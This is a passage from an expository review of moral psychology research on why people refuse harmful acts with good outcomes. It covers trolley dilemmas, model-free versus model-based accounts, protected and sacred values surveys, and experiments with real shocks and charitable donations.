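Shenhav and Greene's ratings may contain some of this too. In their 48 dilemmas, options that felt worse tended to get lower ratings for results (a correlation of −0.42). People may have underrated the results of acts that repelled them, or the acts that repelled them most may really have led to worse results, such as a more painful death. Either way, the average of 0.91 shows that repulsion didn't stop people from recognizing which option saved more lives.

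Liu and colleagues go further and say it is striking how few people accept that a moral act can have bad effects. Their correlations don't establish that such people are rare. An opponent of the death penalty who believes it deters some crime, though less than its supporters think, fits the correlation and also shows a reversal. Nearly half the opponents of Baron and Jurney's gasoline tax thought it would do more good than harm, so a good many people do accept a conflict between their moral judgment and the effects they expect.

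The shift in beliefs is probably smaller where the facts are harder to dispute. A trolley story states that five people will live, which leaves readers little room for doubt. The number of murders the death penalty prevents is uncertain, so supporters and opponents can each pick a figure that suits them. The shift should be smallest when people compare results with no act attached, such as 7 deaths against 10, because the question contains nothing to condemn.

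### Stored values for acts and computed values for results

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed an explanation for why a person's evaluation of an act can disagree with their evaluation of its result. Both drew on research into how people and animals learn from reward and punishment, which distinguishes two ways of choosing. A *model-based* system predicts what each act would lead to and how good each result would be. A *model-free* system uses a value stored for each act, which past rewards and punishments have raised or lowered, and doesn't consider results when it chooses.

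Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, illustrate the difference between model-based and model-free decisions with the journey home from work. When a road is closed, a model-based traveller can plan a new route from their knowledge of the town. A purely model-free traveller has to try the other routes and see how each turns out. The stored values that model-free decisions rely on are quick to use and usually right, but they are wrong when a normally good act leads somewhere bad or a normally bad act leads somewhere good. Pushing a person nearly always ends badly, but in the footbridge dilemma, pushing one man to his death saves five people.

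Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third value, which comes from people's Pavlovian reflex to hold back when they expect something awful. The reflex doesn't depend on learning about particular acts, since keeping still is often sensible when some of the things you might do would hurt. On her account, a person's choice reflects the sum of the three values, which a formula like the one in reward models turns into the probability of choosing each act.

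Some invented numbers show how this could explain the difference between pushing the man and dropping him through a trap door.

| Source of the value of acting | Pushing | Trap door |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen results (model-based) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Stored value of this kind of act (model-free) | −1.2 | 0 |
| Reflex to hold back (Pavlovian) | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Total | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Chance of choosing to act | 27% | 62% |

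The two columns have the same result, and the person values it equally in both. Only the other two rows differ. Children learn early that pushing people leads to tears and punishment, but they learn nothing like that about pulling a lever. A shove also brings to mind a more vivid picture of a terrified victim.

Few people have ever killed anyone, so it isn't clear where a stored value for killing would come from. Crockett suggests that people can acquire one by watching others, by following instructions from their parents, or by imagining what would happen, since the model-based system may be able to train the model-free one. This makes the account more plausible but harder to test, because almost any aversion could have come from one of these sources.

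Crockett offers another explanation for the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. When people think ahead, they tend to cut short a line of thought once it reaches something horrible, which researchers call *pruning*. Suppose each life counts for 1, and pruning halves the weight of the horrible event and everything after it on the same line of thought.

1. When a trolley turns onto a side track, the rescue of the five and the death of the one are on separate lines of thought. Pruning halves only the death. The total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.
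2. When the man's body stops the trolley, the rescue comes after his death on the same line. Pruning halves both. The total is 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2.

Without pruning, both plans would be worth 4. With pruning, saving five people by using the man seems less than half as good as saving them with a death as a side effect. Both totals are still positive, so pruning alone wouldn't make anyone refuse either plan. But if stored values and reflexes count 3 against the act, a person would reject using the man and still favour turning the trolley.

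 The side-track plan would then score 1.5, and the plan that uses the man's body would score −1.

If pruning works like this, people refuse because they miscalculate, undercounting the five. They should then also underrate the results of using someone as a means when a researcher asks about them. Shenhav and Greene's volunteers nearly always recognized the better result, which suggests that people can finish the calculation when a question requires it. But Shenhav and Greene don't report means and side effects separately, so this isn't a proper test.

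Some of the best evidence for stored values comes from acts that harm nobody. Cushman and colleagues found in 2012 that people feel an aversion to simulated harmful acts, such as firing a fake gun at someone, even though they know that nothing will happen. A value stored for the act of shooting someone can explain this aversion, but foreseen results can't, since people foresee no harm. Work by Miller and colleagues on the same kind of aversion later inspired similar tests. However, people can feel averse to an act without judging it wrong. An actor may hate firing a prop gun on stage, for example, without thinking it immoral. Evidence linking such feelings to moral judgments has to come from elsewhere, such as Shenhav and Greene's weight of −0.30.

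Lockwood and colleagues tested whether people rely more on stored values when someone else could get hurt. Thirty-six people each made 272 choices to avoid painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. In each round they chose between two pictures, and their choice took them to one of two coloured zones. There they chose between two more pictures, and that choice led to a shock or no shock. Each of the first two pictures usually led to its own zone, but about 30% of the time it led to the other one.

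Those unusual rounds distinguish the two systems. Suppose you choose the left picture, which normally leads to the blue zone, but this time it takes you to the yellow zone, where your next choice produces a shock. A model-free learner lowers the value it gives the left picture because a shock followed that choice. A model-based learner infers that the yellow zone is dangerous and chooses left again, since left is the best way to avoid that zone.

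People mixed model-free and model-based learning, but they were more model-free when the shocks were for the stranger. On a scale where lower numbers mean more model-free, they averaged 0.45 for the stranger and 0.55 for themselves. The difference arose because they were quicker to abandon their opening choice when it was followed by a shock to the stranger than by one to themselves, even when the shock was a fluke. They took equally long to choose in both conditions, so they probably weren't just paying less attention to the stranger.

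The difference is small and comes from a small sample, and people don't have moral rules about coloured pictures. The result shows how an aversion to an act could begin, with people thinking worse of a choice they made because harm to someone else followed it. It doesn't show that rules against killing began that way.

Crockett's account also doesn't specify how broadly a stored value applies. She describes an aversion to harm by physical contact, but Greene and colleagues found that people judged pushing someone with a pole about as bad as using bare hands, so contact isn't the feature that matters. She could reply that people store a value for shoving someone, with or without a pole. But if the category can change to fit each new result, the account explains the results without predicting them. In the CNI studies, people who thought about their reasons also became *more* sensitive to moral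 norms, whereas careful thought should weaken a norm if it were only a stored aversion.

### Learning which way of deciding works

If people learn the value of acts from experience, they may also learn which way of deciding works better. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested this in four experiments with 2,328 people. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. After each choice, they read what happened.

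In one dilemma, you are on a rope ladder in a sinking ferry, and a man below you has frozen and is blocking everyone behind him. Someone shouts that you should push him off. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a world where cost-benefit reasoning always turned out well or one where following the rule always did.

| Choice | If cost-benefit reasoning pays off | If rules pay off |
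|---|---|---|
| Push the man | He dies and the others escape | The ladder falls with him and everyone dies |
| Don't push him | He goes on blocking the ladder and everyone dies | He falls by himself and dies, and the others escape |

In eight of the dilemmas, as in this one, acting was the cost-benefit option. In the other five, acting was what the rule required, for example quitting a job that involves testing vaccines on animals. So a participant who learned always to act, or never to act, wouldn't always choose the option with the good outcome.

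In the first experiment, when the cost-benefit option paid off, the share of people who chose it rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. When following rules paid off, that share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The two groups were about 4 points apart before anyone had seen an outcome and 24 points apart at the end. The other three experiments produced the same kind of change.

Participants' moral judgments changed less than their choices. Before each choice, participants rated how morally right the proposed act was, from 0 to 100. When cost-benefit reasoning led to good outcomes, ratings of cost-benefit acts rose by about 6 points over the 13 dilemmas. The second experiment found no reliable change in ratings, but a combined analysis of all four experiments did find an effect. Maier and colleagues suggest that some participants took the question to be about the act itself, regardless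 of its results, and that people who worry about their reputation may prefer to *say* that they follow rules. On either explanation, a person's rating of an act can fail to reflect all they have learned about results.

Participants' expectations changed too. In the second experiment, they read new dilemmas and estimated how likely each option was to turn out well. People who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed rated cost-benefit acts about 8 points more likely to end well than doing nothing. People who had seen rules succeed rated those acts about 5 points less likely to end well than doing nothing. This doesn't establish that beliefs about results shaped moral choices, which would be the opposite of what Liu and Ditto found. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have come to dislike one way of deciding and then concluded that it must lead to bad results, which would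 be the same process Liu and Ditto found.

To find out what people were learning, Maier and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to each person's choices. One type keeps a running value for each way of deciding. After each dilemma, it moves the value part of the way towards the person's own rating of how things went:

new value = old value + learning rate × (rating − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting value of 0, a result rated +60 raises the value to 12, and a second +60 result raises it to 21.6. Another type of model estimates the probability that a way of deciding will turn out well. If it starts with the equivalent of one good result and one bad one, four more good results raise the estimate from 1/2 to 5/6. Similar models learn only about acting and not acting, and do not distinguish between following rules and cost-benefit reasoning.

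In the three experiments with this analysis, when cost-benefit reasoning led to good outcomes, models in which people learn which way of deciding to use best fit 86% to 93% of participants. When following rules led to good outcomes, those models best fit only 28% to 42%, and most people seemed to be learning whether to act. Maier and colleagues point out that cost-benefit reasoning is a single method, while "follow the rules" covers many separate rules. Someone who learns that it was right not to push a man off a ladder hasn't learned much about whether to buy stolen bank records.

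The lessons carried over to other tasks. People who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed agreed more with statements in favour of harming some people for the greater good. In the second experiment, they also gave more of a real £200 donation to a charity that supports deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, £97.70 on average against £86.73. The donation effect was weak, and the third experiment, with twice as many people, didn't detect it across all participants, though it did among those who had learned about ways of deciding. In the fourth experiment, participants who had learned about ways of deciding still showed the effects about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers, so they were unlikely to be just trying to please the experimenters.

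Maier and colleagues conclude that at most 5% of people are strict deontologists, who would go on following rules however badly it turned out, because their modelling showed signs of learning in at least 95%. This conclusion is too strong, because a participant who learned only to say "no" more often counts as having learned from consequences, even if they never broke a rule. Most defenders of constraints also think that a constraint can give way when enough is at stake, so they should also consider how often keeping it ends in disaster. Finally, the experiment included only 13 fictional dilemmas, and the same way of deciding led to the better outcome every time.

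The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that some people follow a rule partly because following it has worked. The rule then carries information about consequences even if the person following it never thinks about them. In the footbridge case, five people die if the bystander does nothing. If the bystander pushes the man, one person dies if the plan works and six die if it fails. Pushing therefore leads to fewer deaths on average only if such plans work more than one time in five. A person whose experience is that clever plans to hurt someone for the greater good usually fail could do better by always refusing, without estimating the odds each time.

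When people doubt the stated consequences of an act, their refusal can look more like a reversal than it is. Maier and colleagues describe *Terror*, a play in which a fighter pilot shoots down a hijacked airliner with 164 people on board to protect 70,000 in a stadium. The audience acts as the jury, and about 36% find him guilty. Those people may think it wrong to kill 164 people whatever the result. They may also suspect that the passengers could have overpowered the hijacker, or that a country where pilots shoot down airliners will come to regret it. If either suspicion is correct, the pilot overlooked some consequences, and the guilty verdict reflects a better forecast than his.

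How well a rule has worked in the past doesn't matter when the story guarantees the result, as trolley stories do. Someone who still refuses to push is applying a lesson from real life, where results are uncertain, and someone like Baron would call that an error. A defender of constraints would reply that the rule was never a prediction about results. The learning experiments can't settle this disagreement, because where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. They also can't show whether rules or cost-benefit reasoning works better in real life, since Maier and colleagues chose the outcomes.

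The people who didn't change are the most likely to show reversals. In the first experiment, 32% of those in the world where cost-benefit reasoning led to better outcomes still chose the rule in the last dilemma, after 12 outcomes that all favored such reasoning. Some may have thought this dilemma was different, and others may have cared more about keeping the rule than about the result. Participants rated how good or bad the outcomes of only their own choices were, so their answers don't show how many would have preferred the outcome they turned down.

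## Protected values: surveys and questionnaires

In one of Maier and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the participants still chose to follow the rule after a dozen results that favoured breaking it. Some people say beforehand that no result could change their minds. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Mark Spranca proposed that such people follow absolute rules about their own actions. They ran five studies to look for the attitudes such rules should produce.

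### What people say they would never allow

In 1996 Lim and Baron gave a questionnaire based on that theory to more than 200 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. It listed 20 actions, such as logging untouched forest, exporting toxic waste to poorer countries and letting people sell their organs. For each action, the students said whether they did not oppose it, would allow it only if the benefits were great enough, or would not allow it under any circumstances. Lim and Baron counted the last answer as a protected value. Students gave it 54.5% of the time, with no significant difference between countries. Lim and Baron had picked actions likely to provoke that answer, so the figure doesn't show how common protected values are in general.

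The students then agreed or disagreed with statements about each action.

| Statement | Agreed, among those who would allow the action for a great enough benefit | Agreed, among those who would never allow it |
|---|---|---|
| It would not be bad if only a few people did this | 42% | 14% |
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% | 36% |
| Investing in a company or government that does this is wrong | 51% | 84% |
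| People who say anyone needs to do this are just looking out for themselves | 60% | 85% |
| This would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was fine | 62% | 87% |

Baron and Spranca's theory predicts these gaps. Someone whose rule is about the act itself should care less about how often people perform it, and should not want to take part in it. They should also tend to deny that anybody faces a real trade-off, for example by attributing the other side's arguments to selfishness. Students with protected values were also angrier, averaging 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Milder opponents and students who didn't oppose the action at all both averaged about 3.3.

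The evidence that people with protected values ignore quantity is weak. Even among the milder opponents, who said they would weigh costs against benefits, only half agreed that it is worse if twice as many people do it. Some students probably thought the question was whether each person's act becomes more wrong when others join in. A student could answer no and still think that two ruined forests are worse than one.

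The answers about investments are more revealing because the questions separate the judgment of the act from the result. They do this by holding the result fixed, as in the tennis player's choice between speaking and keeping quiet. Baron and Spranca had earlier asked about the last share in a special offer, which somebody else would buy at the same price if you didn't. People with a protected value for forests say it is wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys them, even when the purchase would make no difference to the forests.

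Most students with a protected value thought the action would be wrong in any country, but which actions they ruled out depended on where they lived. Of the Americans, 37% would never allow a ban on art that offends some people, compared with 9% of the Singaporeans, whose government had imposed such bans. Lim and Baron attribute nearly all the national differences to traditional culture or government policy, though they came up with these explanations after seeing the answers. Still, people seem able to learn a rule locally and regard it as universal.

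### Two species or twenty

A protected value can produce a reversal when a person refuses to destroy a little of something to save much more of it. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) used several such cases. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the change in water level would wipe out 2 species downstream. Some people would not open the dam because they did not want to cause the loss of even one species.

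Suppose an official thinks her rule against causing extinctions covers the 2 species downstream, because opening the dam would kill them, but not the 20 that will die if it stays closed, because she wouldn't be the one killing them. If the rule ignores quantity, she would refuse to open the dam even if that would save 200. She might also insist that the engineers could find some other solution, which spares her from admitting that 18 more species will die if she refuses. If she agrees that losing 2 species is better than losing 20, she shows a reversal.

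Her refusal makes more sense as an objection to causing the loss than as a sign that she places infinite value on every species. If each species had infinite value, losing 2 and losing 20 would both be infinitely bad, and she would have no reason to prefer either. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that people with protected values seem to behave as if they placed infinite value on what they protect, but the researchers doubt that the idea is coherent.

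Other refusals are not reversals, because the person prefers the outcome of refusing. In another of Ritov and Baron's cases, a logging company will cut down 1,000 square miles of old forest unless you give it 100 square miles of a national park instead. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing effects*, describe their own unpublished study using similar questions. People with protected values were again more reluctant to trade. But they typically said that the park had historical or sentimental value, or that they had a duty to defend parks against loggers, and they rarely mentioned a rule against causing harm. Someone who values the park more than ten times as much ordinary forest has an unusual preference, but refusing the trade is consistent with it.

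Ritov and Baron measured omission bias by asking people for the largest number of species they would wipe out to save 20 others. Someone who wanted the fewest extinctions would say 19. People with a protected value for what was at stake gave lower numbers than people without one.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, found the same link between protected values and omission bias when 63 people answered eight such questions. On average, people would cause at most about 40% to 50% as much harm as they prevented. The more protected values a person held, the lower this limit was. The correlation was −0.35, which means that the two measures share about 12% of their variation (the square of the correlation). For a single question, the correlation averaged only −0.18, or about 3% of the variation, so most of the differences between people must have other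 causes.

### Duties to act

Tanner and Medin suspected that the way researchers asked the question produced the link between protected values and omission bias. Anyone who would destroy only 10 species to save 20 shows omission bias. To show the opposite bias, a person would have to be willing to destroy more than 20 species to save 20, and hardly anyone would give that answer.

They therefore gave 78 students four environmental decisions in which acting and doing nothing had equal expected results. In their example of the design, 600 people are in danger, a plan would certainly save 200, and doing nothing leaves a one-third chance that all 600 survive. Students who endorsed protected values in three or four of the decisions chose to act 66% of the time, compared with 45% for those who endorsed them in one or none. Students mentioned a moral duty to act in 37% of the cases where they chose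 to act, but mentioned a rule against harmful acts in only 13% of the cases where they chose to do nothing.

Tanner and Medin concluded that protected values can be duties as well as prohibitions, but they measured them differently. Baron and his colleagues ask whether a harmful act is unacceptable however great the benefits, while Tanner and Medin asked whether people should do something helpful "no matter how small the benefits". It isn't surprising that people who endorse a prohibition tend not to act and people who endorse a duty tend to act. The plan in Tanner and Medin's example also saves people without killing anyone, so a rule against killing wouldn't count against it.

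A duty to act "no matter how small the benefits" isn't absolute either. Someone could think a town should clean up its water even if only a few people would benefit, but change their mind if paying for it meant closing every school. Baron and Ritov argue in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* that absolute duties to act are relatively rare, because they could create infinite obligations. You can obey a rule against destroying species by staying at home, but a duty to save every species, whatever the sacrifice, would take all your time and money.

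Tanner and Medin's study can't show whether duties to act cause reversals, because the options in its decisions had equal expected results. A paired-frame test of the dam decision could show this. One version would reverse the default, so that the dam opens automatically each year unless the official keeps it shut.

| Rule the official follows | Dam stays shut unless she opens it | Dam opens unless she keeps it shut |
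|---|---|---|
| Lose as few species as possible | Opens it: 2 lost | Does nothing: 2 lost |
| Never cause an extinction | Does nothing: 20 lost | Does nothing: 2 lost |
| Always rescue species in danger | Opens it: 2 lost | Keeps it shut: 20 lost |

When the dam stays shut by default, an official who always rescues species in danger gives the same answer as one who counts species. When it opens by default, they disagree, because the rescuer saves the 2 species downstream and dooms the 20. A strict enough duty to act could therefore also produce a reversal, but in the opposite direction to omission bias. Researchers could check which of these predicts the choices by also asking people whether they accept the prohibition, the duty or both.

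### How absolute is "never"?

Some people who say an act is never acceptable may not have thought of a good enough reason for it. Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, including dumping trash in a river and testing cosmetics on baby rabbits. The students called the action unacceptable, however great the benefits, 57% of the time. When the interviewer asked them for a benefit that would make the action acceptable, they thought of one for about half of these answers. Yet they changed only about 10% of their absolute answers.

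In a later experiment, Baron and Leshner asked some participants to think of such benefits for only half of the items. The share of absolute answers on those items fell from 48% to 34%, while on the other items it hardly changed (46% and 47%). So the exercise weakened some protected values, but only on the items for which people had just thought of benefits.

They also recorded what happened to each of the 51 absolute answers they challenged. In 18 cases, the person couldn't think of any benefit great enough and kept the absolute answer. In 17, the person thought of one and gave up the absolute answer. In the remaining 16, the person thought of one but still said that no benefit could be great enough. These 16 answers look like contradictions, though some people may have thought their own example too far-fetched to count.

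In 20 of the 33 cases where people thought of a benefit, it was more of the same thing, such as other species saved. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that their earlier questions about trading species for species may have suggested this kind of answer. Someone who said that no benefit could justify an extinction may have been thinking of money. If they would destroy a few species to save more, they might still open the dam.

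Other participants could choose from a longer list of answers. In 38% of cases they said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable, and in 28% they called it unacceptable as a general rule but would make exceptions if they were sure enough. In only 9% of cases did they say that real exceptions exist but people can't recognize them, so it is best never to do it. Someone who gives that answer keeps the rule because of its results. They might have learned, for example, that clever plans to hurt someone usually fail. Since the answer was rare, this reasoning probably doesn't explain most protected values.

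Protected values can also conflict with each other. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being president and having to choose which of two government programmes to cut. When both programmes were protected, participants said in 34% of cases that it would be morally wrong to cut one to spare the other. In 7% of cases they said cutting either would be wrong, which leaves no permissible choice. Brown's proof implies that no single ranking of outcomes can reproduce this view. In 23% of cases they said people can always avoid such choices, compared with 12% when neither programme was protected.

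People with protected values also accept small risks. Baron and Leshner asked participants whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as deaths or extinctions. In some cases, participants said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or not even then. They still approved it in 43% of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and in 8% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10.

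Baron and Leshner consider this inconsistent, because a policy applied repeatedly turns a small probability into actual harm. But a defender of an absolute rule could say that it forbids knowingly destroying a species but allows some tiny risks of doing so. Almost all drivers accept some chance of killing somebody, and most still think they must never kill anyone on purpose. Participants may also have treated 1 in 10 million as zero. So Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125, and people were about as sensitive to it when they had a protected value as when they did not. This is better evidence that quantity matters, although only 29 people had both protected and unprotected values to compare.

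Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", and many of them clearly aren't absolute. But a reversal doesn't require an absolute value. A person might be willing to open a dam and wipe out 2 species to save a million, yet leave it shut when opening it would save only 20.

Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices*, found that the link between protected values and omission bias depends on how researchers ask the question. They gave 74 students the dam case, the forest case and a case about sending food to one refugee camp or another. Half the students had to name the largest harm they would cause, as in Ritov and Baron's study. The other half got a list adapted from Connolly and Reb, and said whether they would open the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species, answering separately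 for each number.

Students with more protected values accepted less harm when they had to name a number (a correlation of −0.57) but more harm when they answered the list (0.38). Their views on unrelated issues, such as jailing people for their political opinions, only weakly predicted their answers. So the pattern seems to depend more on what people value in the case at hand than on a general habit of following rules.

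Bartels and Medin attribute the difference to attention. Asking for the largest acceptable harm draws attention to whether to cause any harm at all, while a list of numbers suggests that some trade is appropriate and draws attention to what the trade achieves. They credit Daniel Kahneman with a comparison to an heirloom. A person may be reluctant to sell it at any price, but once they decide to sell, their respect for it may lead them to demand the best price.

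Some students who scored highest for sensitivity to consequences may have felt bound to act whatever the numbers. The list stopped at 18 species out of 20, so anyone who answered yes every time got the highest score. Bartels and Medin mention in a footnote that extreme scores may reflect a plain preference for acting or not acting. A list that went on to 22 or 30 species would have separated students who felt bound to act from those who were comparing the numbers, who would have stopped answering yes at 20.

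People with strong protected values can look unusually rigid or unusually concerned with results, depending on the wording. This seems to conflict with another of Tanner and Medin's findings, that such people were less affected by wording. Students with few protected values chose differently depending on whether the same results were described as lives saved or lives lost, while students with many did not. But that comparison divided 52 students among eight groups, so chance could easily have had a large effect on the result.

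### Offers of money

People seem especially unwilling to trade some things for money. *What's bad is easy* reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied when people treat a trade-off as *taboo*. This typically happens when somebody asks them to put a dollar value on something they care about, such as freedom. Bartels and Medin cite a 2000 study by Tetlock's group as finding that people refuse such trades on moral grounds. Taboos vary by country, though. In Lim and Baron's survey, 58% of the Singaporeans would never allow people to sell their organs, compared with 41% of the Americans and 30% of the Malaysians.

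Refusing to sell something isn't in itself a reversal, because someone who thinks a forest is worth more than any sum of money may prefer the outcome in which it survives. But their answer makes it hard for a government to add up what its citizens want. Baron and Leshner point out that if one person says a forest has infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everybody else says.

Better evidence that people aren't only ranking outcomes would be a case where improving an offer makes it less acceptable. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) report such cases in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*. Their experiments asked Palestinians and Israelis about compromises over issues the participants considered sacred. Offering material incentives increased violent opposition to compromise. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over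 its own sacred values.

A person who cared only about the resulting situation, and expected the rest of the deal to stay the same, should not oppose a compromise more strongly because it comes with money. The participants may have objected to the act of selling something sacred. But the offer of money might also have led them to expect a worse result, for example because they concluded that the other side was getting a bargain or that somebody was bribing their leaders. In that case they aren't showing a reversal, because they think less of both the deal and its outcome.

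These findings make it risky to generalize from the weakly held values in Baron and Leshner's studies. Their participants were mostly students, and many of the questions were about fish, forests and rabbits. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast earlier research on self-recruited American students with random surveys of the publics involved in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They also interviewed leaders on the different sides. Asking people to imagine exceptions might help negotiators, as Baron and Leshner hoped, but a negotiator who takes this as a reason to offer more money could make things worse.

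### Voting against a reform that would do more good than harm

Few of these studies asked the same person to judge both the act and its result. *Norms against voting for coerced reform* (Baron and Jurney, 1993) did, using the gasoline tax and five other compulsory reforms. In the second experiment, Baron and Jurney counted 48% of the tax's opponents as thinking it would do more good than harm. That figure may be too high. They gave opponents a list of reasons and assumed that anyone who didn't tick "no more good than harm" thought the tax was beneficial, but some people may have ticked only the reasons that mattered most to them.

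In their third experiment, they asked 249 people directly whether they would vote for each reform and whether it would do more good than harm. Half considered whether to pass each reform, and the other half considered whether to repeal it before it took effect.

| Reform | Would support it in a vote | Thought it would do more good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on politicians' television advertisements | 66% | 72% |
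| Compulsory flu vaccination | 77% | 82% |
| Compulsory mouthwash for infected students | 75% | 82% |
| Car insurance without the right to sue | 54% | 61% |
| No lawsuits against obstetricians | 59% | 69% |
| Gasoline tax | 60% | 69% |

Across the six reforms, people opposed a reform they thought beneficial in 10.0% of cases and supported one they didn't think beneficial in 2.2%, close to the 13% and 2% in the brain-damage story. For the gasoline tax, the 9-point gap means that at least 9 of every 40 opponents thought the tax would do more good than harm. The true share may be higher, but it is probably well below 48%.

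About a third of people's explanations for opposing a beneficial reform were unclear. Some of these people said the reform wouldn't actually do more good, and others admitted to voting in their own interest, for example because they would want to advertise their own campaign. These people don't show a reversal, so the 10% estimate is too high.

Most of the clear explanations appealed to rights, except for the gasoline tax, where people complained of harm and unfairness. Appeals to rights fit the idea that people are following a rule about acts. In the first experiment, for example, one person refused to give up the right to sue a negligent obstetrician, no matter how severely the authorities disciplined the doctor. Unfairness is harder to classify. Someone who opposes the gasoline tax because it falls hardest on the poor may be thinking of how it leaves money distributed, which is part of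 the outcome. They might agree that the tax does more good than harm in total and still prefer the situation without it.

The surveys may also have missed some reversals. Baron and Jurney suspect that the same moral norms influenced people's judgments of whether a reform was beneficial, as Liu and Ditto found with the death penalty.

Baron and Jurney also tested whether people simply prefer existing laws. After adjusting for how beneficial people thought the reforms were, support for the reforms averaged 63% when people voted on passing them and 67% when they voted on repealing them, so the default made a small difference. But even people voting on repeal supported fewer reforms than they thought beneficial, which a preference for existing laws can't explain.

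## Choices with real consequences

Baron and Jurney asked people how they would vote, but no law depended on the answers. Most of the experiments so far have the same limitation. Someone might condemn a sacrifice on paper but make it when others are about to get hurt, or approve of it and then be unable to go through with it. Psychologists and economists have therefore set up small dilemmas in which a choice has real consequences, or participants believe it does.

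### Shocks for mice and for people

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

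Of the 192 students, 16% let the timer run out without pressing the button. Another 83 students read a description of the same set-up, and 34% of them said they wouldn't press it. So refusals were about half as common when the mice were in the room. With groups this size, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 percentage points.

This is hard to reconcile with Greene's theory that automatic emotion causes refusals. A live mouse should provoke more emotion than a sentence about one, so refusals should have increased. But the five mice were in the room too, and concern for them would favour pressing the button. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people with no experience of such situations may misjudge what they would do, or that people give written answers partly to look virtuous.

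The students had also rated the sacrifice in ten standard dilemmas. These ratings predicted what students said they would do in the written mouse dilemma, where each extra point of approval on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing to press the button. They did not reliably predict who pressed the real button. Evans and Brandt pointed out that this doesn't show that the ratings predicted one choice better than the other, and when they tested that difference directly, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, conceded that their sample was too small to settle the question. The timing may also have mattered, because the students who read about the mice did so right after rating the ten dilemmas, while the others went to the laboratory one to two weeks later.

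The ratings did predict how students experienced the real choice. Those who approved of sacrifices on paper doubted their decision less, felt less uncomfortable and, if they pressed the button, did so sooner.

It is less clear how real the choice felt to the students. Asked afterwards, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Removing the most sceptical students didn't change the results, but someone who half expects nothing to happen has less reason to agonize over the choice. Also, many people who would never trade one human life for five may be willing to trade mice.

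The Ghent group later ran an experiment with people instead of mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) had 794 participants decide whether to let two people receive a real, painful electric shock or to shock a third person instead. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that a participant who wanted to spare the pair had to approach the third person, make eye contact and choose them by pushing a button on their shoulder.

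Participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. In one, a general could bomb a terrorist hideout but would also hit a kindergarten. The answers predicted the real choices "moderately" according to the paper, though Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". The mouse experiment had not reliably found any connection. But the earlier questions were about other dilemmas, so this comparison can't show whether people refuse less often when the same dilemma becomes real.

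Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Suppose someone shocks the single person in the first round. Shocking that person again would make two shocks in total, both for one person, while letting the pair be shocked would make three, one for each person. If they prefer the more even outcome, they let two people suffer to spare one, and a researcher who saw only the second round might think they were following a rule against causing harm. But they broke that rule in the first round, so their second choice reflects the outcome they prefer.

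Participants' reasons also help distinguish reversals from apparent ones. Some left the pair to be shocked because they thought pain was easier to bear in company. Their choice was not a reversal, because they had an unusual view of which outcome was better, like the parent who thinks 7 deaths from a vaccine are worse than 10 from a disease. Another participant said, "I did not want to be responsible for who was the victim." That person may well have agreed that one shock was better than two, in which case the refusal was a reversal.

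### Meals, medicine and money

The Ghent mouse study was not the first trolley experiment with real consequences, as Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in a commentary on it, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. In 2015 they had published an experiment in which participants could divert meals among children in an orphanage. *Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2022) reports that the three found no difference between what people did and what they judged to be right.

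Bostyn and Roets object that the children would not have had the extra meals without the experiment, so every choice left them better off. This criticism is fair and applies to most research of this kind, because researchers can't kill or seriously injure people and usually put a benefit at risk instead. Taking a meal from one child to feed several is numerically similar to pushing one man off a bridge to save several, but a constraint against killing hardly applies to taking a meal.

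Bénabou and colleagues came closest to a real life-and-death choice. They worked with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, where €380 pays to treat five patients, one of whom would otherwise be expected to die. Participants could save three lives this way, but only by actively sacrificing one that would otherwise have been saved. About 25% refused, whether the lives were real or hypothetical.

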